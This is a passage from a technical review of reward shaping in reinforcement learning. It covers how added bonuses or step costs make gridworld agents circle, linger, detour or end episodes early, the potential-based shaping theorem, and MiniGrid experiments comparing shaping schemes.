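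Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested the effect of always-positive rewards in MiniGrid. In the kind of imitation learning they studied, a second network scores how closely the agent's moves resemble an expert's, and this score replaces the task reward. In one common version, the score is always positive. To isolate the effect of the sign, they ran the method without training the second network, so every step gave the same reward of about 0.69. PPO agents failed in every test episode on all five tasks. When they trained the second network as well, success rose to only 3% on an empty board and stayed at 0% on the other four tasks. The episodes ran to the time limit.

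Their mathematical argument is about an agent that gets a fixed reward for each move the expert would make and nothing for other moves. Pacing beats finishing whenever the discount factor γ is at least 0.618. This is the circling problem with no reward for the goal, so the size of the bonus cancels out. This is also why the circling threshold only applies when γ is above 0.618. Below that, the agent discounts later bonuses so heavily that no bonus is large enough to make circling worthwhile.

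Harutyunyan and colleagues also added a one-sided bonus to a task where the agent must keep a pole balanced on a cart for as long as possible. The bonus did less harm there than on the grid, because prolonging the episode to collect more of it also means keeping the pole up.

### Detours

A designer can stop an agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly by paying it only once. A one-time bonus can still change the route. On the open 5×5 grid, every cell lies on some shortest route, so a single subgoal costs nothing. But suppose there is a one-time bonus b in each of the two remaining corners. A shortest route passes through only one of them. Visiting both takes 16 steps: 4 to the first corner, 8 across the board to the second and 4 more to the goal. The extra bonus comes on the twelfth step, so the detour is worth taking when

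γ¹¹b > γ⁷ − γ¹⁵, which gives b > (1 − γ⁸)/γ⁴ ≈ 0.413

The agent still reaches the goal in every episode, but its return on the task reward drops from 0.698 to 0.463. On a board with a key and a door, a one-time bonus for the key could have the same effect, because the agent might fetch the key even when the door is already open.

### Ending early

Step costs help the agent search, as Koenig and Simmons showed, but they also make it cheaper to end the episode sooner. Suppose every step costs c and there is a lava cell next to the start, with no penalty for entering it. An agent that steps straight into the lava has a return of −c. One that walks to the goal gets 0.698 − 6.73c. The lava is better when

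c > γ⁶(1 − γ)/(1 − γ⁷) ≈ 0.122

The agent receives no rewards after an episode ends, so ending it is worth zero, which is better than continuing if the agent can expect only negative rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that if all rewards are negative, an idealised agent that knows its environment takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards so that they are all positive makes the agent avoid such actions. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, but in a task with terminal states it can make the agent seek or avoid them.

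*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, isolates the effect in a task with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out or move to the third, which ends the episode. Alternating is best if every step gives a reward of 1, and ending the episode is best if every step gives −1. The 90 gridworlds described in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) were designed to include both cases. In 30 of them, the best policy loops forever. In another 30, it is always best to end the episode eventually, but the cell that ends it may be a failure cell.

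Jena and colleagues also ran their experiment with a constant reward of about −0.69 per step, and the results depended on what else could end the episode. On the empty board, the goal is the only exit, and success was 100%. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode either way, and success was 0%. In GoToDoor, any of four doors ends the episode but only the red one counts. Success was 38%, not far above the 25% that an agent would get by going to the nearest door. In DoorKey, the goal is the only exit, so a shortcut can't explain the 25% success rate. Those agents probably never learned to use the key and the door.

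### When a larger goal reward or a time limit helps

The obvious remedy is to increase the reward for reaching the goal. The table shows how large that reward must be to outweigh an added reward or penalty of 1 when there is no time limit.

| Extra reward or cost of 1 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for every step closer (circling) | 8.7 | 48.7 | no amount is enough |
| Reward for every step (lingering) | 19 | 99 | no amount is enough |
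| One-time bonus in each of two corners (detour) | 2.4 | 12.4 | no amount is enough |
| Cost of every step, with lava beside the start (ending early) | 8.2 | 7.2 | 7 |

As γ gets closer to 1, the agent loses less by reaching the goal later, so circling, lingering and detours become harder to prevent. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 to help the agent plan further ahead can therefore make a safe bonus harmful. The goal reward needed to prevent the agent from ending the episode early hardly changes, because ending early doesn't involve putting anything off.

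Only the ratio between the goal reward and the bonus matters, so the designer can also shrink the bonus. *ELLA* sizes its bonus so that no failed run scores more than a run of the best policy. A designer who knows roughly how long the task takes or how many subtasks it has can use a larger bonus. With the two corner bonuses, for example, a failed run collects at most 2b, while walking straight to the goal earns at least 0.698, so any b below 0.349 satisfies this rule. The rule doesn't stop the agent from taking a detour to collect the bonuses before reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, it allows any bonus up to 0.466, but the detour is already worth taking at 0.081.

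A time limit caps what the agent can collect by circling. Whether this helps depends on whether the agent can observe how much time is left. If it can, the threshold of 0.114 doesn't change, because one extra lap is worthwhile exactly when endless laps are. With a limit of 100 steps and a bonus above this threshold, the best policy keeps circling and enters the goal on step 100. Its success rate is 100%, but its task return is only 0.006.

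If the agent can't see how many steps remain, it must either enter at once or pace until time runs out. A limit of 100 steps barely changes the threshold, which becomes 0.116, while a limit of 20 raises it to 0.29. With a limit of 10, the agent has time for only one lap, and pacing is never better than entering at once. But a random agent needs about 107 steps on average to find the goal on this board, so a limit short enough to prevent pacing also makes the goal much harder to find. The limit also has no effect on the learned values if a Q-learning agent's last update before the cut-off still includes the value of the next state, because the agent then learns as if the episode went on forever.

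A time limit can make a detour worse. With a limit of 15 steps, the agent no longer has time to visit both corners and the goal. A second corner is worth more than the goal only if the bonus exceeds 1/γ⁴ ≈ 1.23, in which case the best policy skips the goal, whereas without the limit it would still reach the goal, but late.

The best way to keep an agent from ending episodes early is to add a penalty for entering the lava. An agent that never finds the goal accumulates discounted step penalties of at most c/(1 − γ), or 20c, so a lava penalty of more than 19c on top of the step penalty makes entering the lava worse than wandering forever. This works even if the agent hasn't found the goal. A larger goal reward doesn't help such an agent, because it has never received that reward.

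A more direct way to prevent circling is to penalize steps in the wrong direction. Jena and colleagues replaced scores that keep a single sign with one that can be positive or negative. In their analysis, an agent that gains R for each expert move and loses R for any other does better by finishing than by moving back and forth, whatever the discount factor. Success on the five tasks ranged from 91% to 100%. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already traced some well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that are not potential-based.

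### Changed optimum or stuck learner

An agent can fail in all of these ways even when the best policy still goes to the goal. On the board with lava next to the start, for example, a step penalty of 0.05 is well below the threshold of 0.122, and walking to the goal has a return of 0.36. But an agent has to find the goal before it can learn this. If it searches for 107 steps before getting there, its return is about −0.99, while stepping straight into the lava has a return of −0.05. The agent may well learn to step into the lava at once and never learn the path to the goal.

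Irpan (2018) reports a similar case second-hand in a blog post on the difficulties of reinforcement learning. A colleague was training an agent to navigate a room, and walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Negative rewards were common and positive ones were too hard to get, so the agent learned to leave as quickly as possible. The anecdote doesn't include enough detail to tell whether any policy had a positive return, and so whether the reward or the learner was at fault. Irpan thinks stuck learners are much more common than true reward hacking. In one example of a stuck learner, a simulated cheetah learned to move along on its back instead of running. Irpan guesses that it first found that falling forward was better than standing still, and then improved on that.

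Added rewards can also help an agent that is stuck pursuing a lesser goal. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) describes a maze with an easily reached goal worth 0.5 and a harder one worth 1. A second learner, which chose where to add rewards, placed them along the path to the better goal, and the agent gradually switched to it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, however, a goal worth 0.5 is a better choice than one worth 1 if it is at least 14 steps closer.

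A designer can tell the two problems apart by comparing the learned policy's return, shaping included, with that of a policy known to reach the goal. If the learned policy earns more, the reward favours the wrong behaviour, and further training will only make the agent better at it, as happened on Harutyunyan and colleagues' grid. If the learned policy earns less, the agent is stuck on a worse policy, and more exploration may help.

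This comparison changes the interpretation of an experiment in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020), which trained agents on 8×8 grids that were never reset. In the hunting task, the agent had to pick up an axe and catch a deer. In the factory task, it had to collect wood and metal from workers and combine them. Each completed task earned a reward of 100. One group of agents also received a distance reward of −0.01 times the distance to the next subgoal at each step, plus 1 for picking up a resource. Another also received a "one-time reward" of 1 for picking up a resource and −100 for dropping it. A third group received only the sparse reward but started in an easier environment, for example one where deer walked towards the agent.

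Co-Reyes and colleagues tested all the agents on the original tasks, with 10 training runs and 100 test boards per task. The agents with the sparse reward and the easier start did better than both shaped groups on every task, most clearly on hunting and factory. The shaped agents' failures look like reward hacking. In one hunting episode, an agent trained with the distance reward walked up to the axe and then to the deer without touching either. An agent trained with the one-time reward picked up the axe and then stood still. In another task, an agent repeatedly dropped and picked up a piece of metal until its 100 steps ran out.

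Co-Reyes and colleagues blame the bias in the shaped rewards, but these agents weren't maximising those either. Catching the deer would have given a reward of 100, while standing still with the axe added nothing. The distance penalty can't explain the hovering, because it is at most 0.14 per step on an 8×8 board. The agent with the metal should have lost 100 each time it dropped the metal. In all three cases, the agent would have received more reward by completing the task, so it was probably stuck. The factory task may be an exception. Agents combine objects by dropping one onto another, and if the penalty applied to that drop too, it would have cancelled the reward for finishing.

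The sparse reward's success also depended heavily on the easier start. Without the easier start or resets, agents with the sparse reward solved none of the salad-making test boards, where the task is to gather and combine two ingredients. With resets, they solved 12%. In the factory task, an agent acting at random needed an average of 908 steps to get its first reward in the original environment and 407 in the easier one. The shaped agents had no such help, so the experiment can't show which reward works better under equal conditions.

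## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The thresholds for circling, lingering and detours depend on the board, the discount factor and the goal reward, so a designer who adds bonuses by hand has to recalculate them for every task. Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping reward that avoids this work because it leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment, however large the extra rewards are.

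### The theorem and two proofs

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. A step from s to s' then earns, on top of the task reward R, the shaping reward

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

If the potential is higher for cells closer to the goal, the agent gains shaping reward by approaching the goal and loses it by moving away. The bonus that sent the simulated bicycle in circles did not penalize moving away. The theorem is that a policy is optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for R alone.

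One proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so it cancels. In a task that never ends, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, it is zero if the final state has a potential of zero. Either way, every path from s₀ earns the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀), so shaping can't favour one policy over another. This also holds when moves have random results, because the total is the same whichever path the agent ends up taking.

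On the open 5×5 grid with γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 at the goal, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so it is 0 at the goal and −8 at the start. From a cell at distance d, the shaping reward is 0.95 + 0.05d for a step closer and −0.95 + 0.05d for a step away. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects shaping rewards of 1.35 on the first step, 1.30 on the second, and down to 1.00 on the last. With discounting, these add up to exactly 8. Shaping therefore raises the agent's return from 0.698 to 8.698. It raises the return of a route with one wrong step from 0.630 to 8.630, and that of wandering forever from 0 to 8.

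Suppose the agent stands next to the goal, steps back and returns before entering it. The step back earns −0.90 and the return earns 1.05, or 0.9975 after discounting, so the loop yields a net shaping reward of 0.0975. Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward at all. This gain can't make the loop worthwhile, because the loop also delays everything that comes after it. Entering the goal earns a shaping reward of 1, and delaying that by two steps reduces its value by 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, which cancels the gain exactly. The agent still loses by delaying the task reward, as it would without shaping.

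The second proof, which Klassen sets out in his slides, uses the Bellman equation. This equation expresses the value of an action under the best policy through the values at the next state, where E is the average over possible next states:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s', b)]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s') on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', b) − Φ(s'))]

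This is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. For γ below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best action values with shaping are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping shifts all the action values in a state by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Next to the goal, for example, entering it is worth 1, bumping into the edge 0.95 and stepping back 0.9025. With shaping, the values are 2, 1.95 and 1.9025.

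The same relation holds for any fixed policy, so a policy that is near-optimal under the shaped reward is equally close to optimal on the task. For example, a policy whose shaped return is 0.01 below the best possible also has a task return 0.01 below the best possible.

Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches the terminal state. Klassen repairs his row of four positions by giving them potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward is still worth 2, but a step back is now worth −4 instead of −1. Going forward and then back therefore loses 2, the same as with no shaping.

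### What the converse rules out

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that for any shaping reward without the potential-based form, there is some environment where adding it changes the best policy. This does not prove that every such reward does harm. In their summary, other changes to the reward "may yield suboptimal policies" unless the designer assumes more about the environment.

With a bonus of 0.1 for every step closer to the goal, the best policy on the 5×5 grid is still to walk straight to the goal, because the bonus is below the circling threshold of 0.114. Halving the goal reward lowers the threshold to 0.057, so the same bonus on the same grid makes circling the best policy. A designer who knows the grid and the task reward can use such a bonus safely, but without that knowledge, only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

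The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose two routes between the same two states earn different totals of shaping reward. Then a task reward can make the route with the smaller total slightly better, and adding the shaping reward will make the other route better instead. Shaping avoids this for every task reward only if all routes between the same two states earn the same total. In that case, the designer can pick any starting state and define Φ(s) as the total shaping reward earned on the way from there to s, so the shaping reward is a difference of potentials.

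Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant also leaves the best policy unchanged, but it only changes their scale, so it gives the agent no guidance. The 1999 result covers reward changes that preserve the best policies in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve the best policies of a given task. This set is larger, as the bonus of 0.1 shows, but designers often don't know enough about the environment to use it.

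### The 1999 grid experiments

The theorem holds for any potential, including useless ones. The ideal choice is the true value of each state under the best policy, as in Laud's opportunity value. Klassen notes that every state then has value zero in the shaped task. Ng, Harada and Russell tested how much a rough estimate of these values would help.

Their first task was an n×n grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1 and there was no discounting. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The random moves cancel out on average, so an agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 cells of progress per step. From a distance of d cells it should need about d/0.8 steps, which suggests the potential

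Φ₀(s) = −d/0.8

The experiments compared no shaping, this potential and half of it. The full potential adds 1.25 to the reward for a step closer to the goal and subtracts 1.25 for a step away. After including the step cost and the chance of slipping, an attempt to move towards the goal earns 0 on average and an attempt to move away earns −2. With half the potential, the averages are −0.5 and −1.5, so moving towards the goal still earns more, but the difference is half as large. Without shaping, both attempts earn −1, and the agent can't tell them apart until it has learned something about the cells they lead to.

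In the second task, the agent had to collect four flags in a fixed order and then go to the goal, so the state included the number of flags collected so far, n. The potential used this number and an estimate t of the steps needed to reach the goal:

Φ₀(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

There are five targets, counting the goal, and the 0.5 treats the agent as halfway to its next one. Each flag the agent reaches raises the potential by t/5. The potential is constant between flags, so the agent is rewarded for reaching each one but gets no guidance about which way to walk. A second, more finely tuned potential gave a closer estimate. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes how shaping made the agent learn the route through the targets faster.

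Unlike some one-time bonuses, the flag rewards can't make a detour worthwhile, because every completed run earns the same shaping total of 0.9t, made up of t/5 for each of the four flags and t/10 for the step into the goal. If the agent could also reach the goal without the flags, it would receive the full 0.9t on entering and would have no reason to collect them.

### A potential works like a starting value table

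A shaping reward that adds the same total to every path can still help the agent learn, because it has the same effect as changing the agent's initial action values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows this by comparing two Q-learning agents. One receives potential-based shaping and starts with some table of action values. The other receives only the task reward, but its initial values for each state s are higher than the first agent's by Φ(s). If both go through the same sequence of steps, their tables change by the same amounts.

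The proof goes one update at a time. The size of an update depends on the gap between what the agent has just observed and its old estimate. For the agent with shaping, this gap is the left side below, and for the other agent it is the right side:

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', b) − Q(s, a) = r + γ max [Q(s', b) + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The two sides are equal, so if the tables differ by Φ before an update, they still differ by Φ after it. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a step from distance 2 to distance 1 on the 5×5 grid, the shaped agent starts with an estimate of 0 and receives 1.05, which raises its estimate to 0.105. The unshaped agent starts at −2, and its next state is worth −1, or −0.95 after discounting. Its estimate also rises by 0.105, a tenth of the difference between −2 and −0.95, to −1.895.

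The two agents also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing values within a state, because adding the same number to every action's value doesn't change the comparison. Nearly all the usual rules work this way, including always taking the highest-valued action, taking it except for occasional random moves, and softmax, which picks higher-valued actions with higher probability. For small environments, Wiewiora therefore advises putting the potential into the starting table and leaving the reward alone. The proof extends to Sarsa and similar algorithms, but not to a neural network, whose outputs a designer can't set state by state.

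Shaping therefore speeds up learning by giving the agent better starting values, and bad starting values can slow learning. Wiewiora points out that Koenig and Simmons's results on starting values are therefore also relevant to choosing a potential.

Minus the distance to the goal is a bad choice of potential here. It corresponds to a starting table with −8 in the start corner, where the true best value is about 0.7. Suppose the agent's table starts at zero, the agent always takes the action with the highest value, and its first move is into the edge of the board. Its potential stays at −8, so the shaping reward is 0.95 × (−8) + 8 = 0.4. This raises the value of moving into the edge above zero, while the untried actions stay at zero, so the agent repeats that move forever and never learns the best policy, which is still to walk to the goal.

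Adding 9 to every potential except the goal's fixes this. A bump in the corner now earns −0.05, while a step closer still earns a positive reward and a step away a negative one. Viewed as starting values in the table, the potentials are now optimistic. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) studies such shifts in general and warns of a side effect that also occurs here. The cell next to the goal now has potential 8 and the goal still has 0, so entering the goal earns 1 − 8 = −7. An agent that has just found the goal will therefore avoid it until it has lowered its other estimates.

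Even with perfect potentials, learning speed depends on the initial action values. Müller and Kudenko used the true state values as potentials on a 25×25 grid with a reward only at the goal. When all action values started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, the agent soon performed well, but its performance took much longer to settle because the shaped value of a correct action is also 0, so the agent couldn't distinguish it from an action it had never tried. Starting the values 0.01 away from 0 solved this.

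### Terminal states need a potential of zero

The sum of the shaping rewards along a path contains the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the path ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that ignoring this term can break the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. In his example, an agent in a state with potential 0 chooses between two terminal states. The first gives a task reward of 0 and has potential 1,000, and the second gives 100 and has potential 10. With shaping, the first option is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worse option whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1.

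With discounting, shaping can change the best policy even when there is only one goal. In the 5×5 grid, with minus the distance to the goal as the potential, subtracting 2 from every potential, including the goal's, leaves the differences between cells unchanged. But wandering forever then has a shaped return of 10, while walking straight to the goal has 10 + 0.698 − 2 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 9.37, so the best policy is to stay away from the goal.

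Grześ's rule sets the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends in. In his example, this gives the two options their correct values, 0 and 100. He had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward on the final step, but that only moves the problem one step earlier. If an extra state with the same misleading potential came before each terminal state, the agent would gain the difference in potential on entering the extra state and keep it. With a terminal potential of zero, the shaping reward on the last step cancels that gain.

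The rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode. The agent's last state counts as terminal for that episode, even though it keeps its usual potential in others. Wiewiora's equivalence implies an exception. If the learning algorithm treats the cut-off as an interruption and still includes the next state's value in its last update, the update should also include that state's potential.

Lingering and ending early both come from breaking the same rule, that the potential must be zero in a terminal state. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Setting the terminal potential to zero means the final step must add c/(1 − γ) instead of c. With γ = 0.95, that is 20c, exactly the discounted total the agent would collect from the constant by staying on the board forever, so a positive c gives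 it no reason to linger. If c is negative, as with a step penalty, the agent receives 20 times that penalty on its final step, whether it leaves through the goal or the lava, so it gains nothing by ending early.

### Turning arbitrary bonuses into safe ones

Designers often find it easier to name good actions than to assign potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that would accept any bonus and convert it automatically. While the agent learns its task, it also learns a second set of values, Φ(s, a), which treat the negative of the bonus as their reward. Once these values are accurate, they satisfy

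Φ(s, a) = −(bonus) + γ × (average of Φ at the next state and action)

so γΦ at the next step minus Φ at the current one equals, on average, the bonus. The method uses the latest estimates of Φ as a potential that changes during training. On the 20×20 grid where the raw bonus for moving right or down made the agent worse over time, the converted bonus made it learn significantly faster than an agent with no bonus.

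If the shaping reward equals the bonus on average once Φ has settled, the agent is again maximising the task reward plus the bonus, and some bonuses change the best policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) explains why the method doesn't always preserve the best policy. A potential that depends on the action shifts each action value by a different amount, so the agent has to add the potential back before it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that only the initial potential matters, and that starting it at zero makes this correction unnecessary. That is true only for the first step of training, because the shift at every later step is the current potential, which is no longer zero.

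Behboudian and colleagues showed the effect on a 2×2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.3 and a bonus of 1 for every move away from the goal. From a cell next to the goal, entering the goal is worth 1. Stepping away and back forever collects the bonus on every other step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.10. The agents with converted bonuses did not learn the best policy for the task, even with more random exploration. Agents that added the current potential back did.

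However, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice when the bonus rewarded moves towards the goal. With a positive bonus, the learned potential becomes increasingly negative, and it falls fastest for the recommended actions. The agent receives its shaping rewards while the potential is still near zero but later adds back the latest, more negative value, which counts against the actions the bonus was meant to encourage.

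With their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns its action values from the task reward alone and learns the value of the advice separately. To pick an action, it adds the two, giving the advice a weight that falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes. PIES found the best policy despite bad advice on the 2×2 grid, and with good advice on the 20×20 grid it learned faster than the unadvised agent.

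The guarantee is less impressive than it sounds, because bad advice can't permanently harm an agent that ends up ignoring it. The number of episodes also matters. On the 2×2 grid, 5 worked best with the bad advice and 50 with the good. The researchers chose these numbers knowing which advice was bad, but a designer who needs protection from bad advice usually doesn't know that it is bad.

### Bonuses that the agent has to pay back

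Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, raise a further difficulty because they depend on the agent's earlier steps as well as the current one. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes and co-workers give the agent these bonuses as usual, then subtract them on the last step of the episode. The amount subtracted for each bonus grows with the delay to offset discounting. At γ = 0.95, a bonus of 0.1 received 20 steps before the end leads to a subtraction of 0.1/0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.28. The discounted sum of the bonuses and subtractions is therefore zero for every episode.

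Subtracting the bonuses later keeps the best policy unchanged if the bonus at each step doesn't depend on later actions. When the agent makes a decision, the amount still to be subtracted for past bonuses is already fixed, and any new bonus will be canceled by its own subtraction. Bonuses for novelty or surprise meet this condition, but bonuses for keeping many future options open generally don't.

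A large penalty at the end of an episode can teach the agent that the last part, including the goal, is bad. Forbes and co-workers therefore tried two changes. The first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the amount taken back at the end is about zero on average. The second takes each bonus back after a fixed number of steps instead of at the end.

All the variants were tested with PPO on MiniGrid's 8×8 DoorKey board. An agent received a bonus proportional to 1/n for its nth visit to a cell within an episode, counted separately with and without the key. This bonus can make it worthwhile to wait around before going to the goal. Training lasted 10 million steps, with at most 640 steps per episode. The table gives the results for the largest bonus tested at a discount factor of 0.995.

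| Treatment of the bonus | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Raw bonus, never repaid | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid on the last step | did not converge | 634.7 |
| Repaid on the last step, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
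| Repaid after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

With the raw bonus, the agent reached the goal, which it did not do with the task reward alone, but it took about 25 more steps than necessary. Repaying the bonus after 10 steps removed most of that delay and cut the training time to a fifth. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a setting in which the bonus changed the best policy less often, the raw bonus did little harm and the agent also learned the task without a bonus, so there was less for the conversion to improve.

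All the repaid bonuses have the same best policy in theory, but the results range from 36 steps to outright failure. Forbes and co-workers suggest that late repayment keeps the agent from learning that the bonuses are worthless overall. This helps it explore, but can also prevent it from ever settling on the shortest route. The comparison appears to rest on one training run per variant, spread over 16 parallel copies of the environment, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

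### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as the agent learns, as Laud did when he started all potentials at zero and raised them along the way. Bahrpeyma brings the results on such methods together in one framework. The basic theorem, which Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012, allows the potential to change at every step as long as the shaping reward is

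F = γΦₖ₊₁(s') − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the version in use when the agent leaves s and Φₖ₊₁ the version in use when it arrives at s'. The agent then leaves s' under the same version with which it arrived, so the terms cancel as before and only −Φ₀(s₀) remains. If a program computes both terms with the old version and then switches, the agent arrives at one potential and leaves from another, and the difference stays in its return.

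This can easily go wrong in algorithms that store past steps and reuse them for learning. If the algorithm updates a stored step's arrival term but keeps the old departure term, the shaping terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both terms with the current potential is sound until the potential changes again, because it amounts to ordinary shaping with a fixed potential. But each change gives the agent a different learning problem, and the theorem doesn't cover how well an algorithm learns across a series of them.

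Bahrpeyma also limits where the guarantee applies. If the potential changes on a fixed schedule, the designer can treat time as part of the state, and the result carries over to the original task. If the potential depends on the agent's value estimates or stored experience, these would also have to be part of the state, and a proof about that much larger system doesn't imply that the best policies for the original task are unchanged.

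Some newer methods don't use the potential-based form, which the converse permits if they use information about the task. ADOPS, one such method that Bahrpeyma describes, keeps separate estimates of the task value and the bonus value of each action. It adjusts the bonus only where the bonus would otherwise make an inferior action look as good as the best one. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, ADOPS kept the benefit of an exploration bonus, while earlier corrections did no better than using no bonus. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy, and in practice the correction depends on how accurate the agent's estimates are.

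### Invariance preserves a wrong task reward too

All these guarantees compare the shaped reward with the task reward, so they hold even if the task reward is wrong. On the board with the box from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the shorter route earns more task reward but leaves the box stuck. Potential-based shaping adds the same total to both routes, so the shorter one still earns more by the same margin.

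This is true even if the designer uses the potential to protect the box. Suppose the designer lowers the potential by 10 in every state where the box is stuck in a corner, to match the 10 points that the hidden performance function deducts. Without discounting, the agent loses 10 when it pushes the box into the corner and gets the 10 back when it enters the goal, where the potential is zero. A penalty protects the box only if the agent never recovers the lost points, and adding such a penalty changes the task reward.

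## What the guarantee leaves out: learning speed, deaths and loops during training

Policy invariance guarantees only that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. It doesn't cover how long an agent takes to find that policy or what the agent does during training. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, treat these as separate questions and write that a poor potential "can only slow learning". In the experiments below, an agent with a poor potential sometimes learned nothing in three million steps.

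### A pre-registered test on two MiniGrid boards

Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 160 PPO agents on MiniGrid's SimpleCrossing and LavaCrossing tasks. They published their conditions, measures and statistical tests before starting the runs, so they couldn't pick the most favorable comparison afterwards. In both tasks, the agent starts in one corner and the goal is in the opposite corner. The gap in the wall or lava changes position between episodes, but the shortest route always takes 12 moves, plus some turns.

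The agent sees only a 7×7 or 5×5 patch of the board and has no memory. The program that computes the shaping reward uses the full map, so it can pass on information that the agent can't see. There were four main rewards:

- **Sparse:** the task reward alone.
- **Straight-line:** potential-based shaping with Φ = −d/D, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal and D is its value at the start.
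- **Shortest-path:** potential-based shaping with Φ = −b/B, where b is the number of moves to the goal around walls and lava, and B is its value at the start.
- **One-sided:** a bonus for any increase in the straight-line potential, with no charge for a decrease.

Both potentials are −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, and γ is 0.99. Each setting had ten runs of three million steps. Every 20,000 steps, the researchers tested the agent on 20 separate maps with shaping switched off. The table gives the mean area under the success curve (AUC) with its standard deviation, and the share of training episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava. It also includes two conditions explained below, a lava penalty and a shifted potential.

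| Task and view | Reward | AUC | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | Sparse | 0.56 ± 0.32 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.225 |
| | Straight-line | 0.45 ± 0.35 | 0.61 | 3 | 0.533 |
| | Straight-line with lava penalty | 0.47 ± 0.39 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.563 |
| | Shortest-path | 0.84 ± 0.09 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.289 |
| | One-sided | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 | 10 | 0.077 |
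| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | Sparse | 0.44 ± 0.29 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.187 |
| | Straight-line | 0.45 ± 0.31 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.582 |
| | Shortest-path | 0.79 ± 0.12 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.430 |
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | Sparse | 0.89 ± 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | – |
| | Straight-line | 0.90 ± 0.08 | 0.97 | 0 | – |
| | Shortest-path | 0.88 ± 0.13 | 0.98 | 0 | – |
| | One-sided | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 | 10 | – |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | Sparse | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0.96 | 0 | – |
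| | Straight-line | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.93 | 0 | – |
| | Shortest-path | 0.65 ± 0.45 | 0.68 | 3 | – |
| | Shifted shortest-path | 0.61 ± 0.37 | 0.76 | 2 | – |

To compare two rewards, Khabibullaev and Dandekar went through all 184,756 ways of dividing the 20 runs into two groups of ten. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the observed one, adjusted upwards for the number of comparisons. The 95% intervals are not adjusted. They pre-registered all the comparisons in this table.

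| Task and view | Comparison | Difference in AUC | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | Shortest-path minus straight-line | +0.39 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 0.014 |
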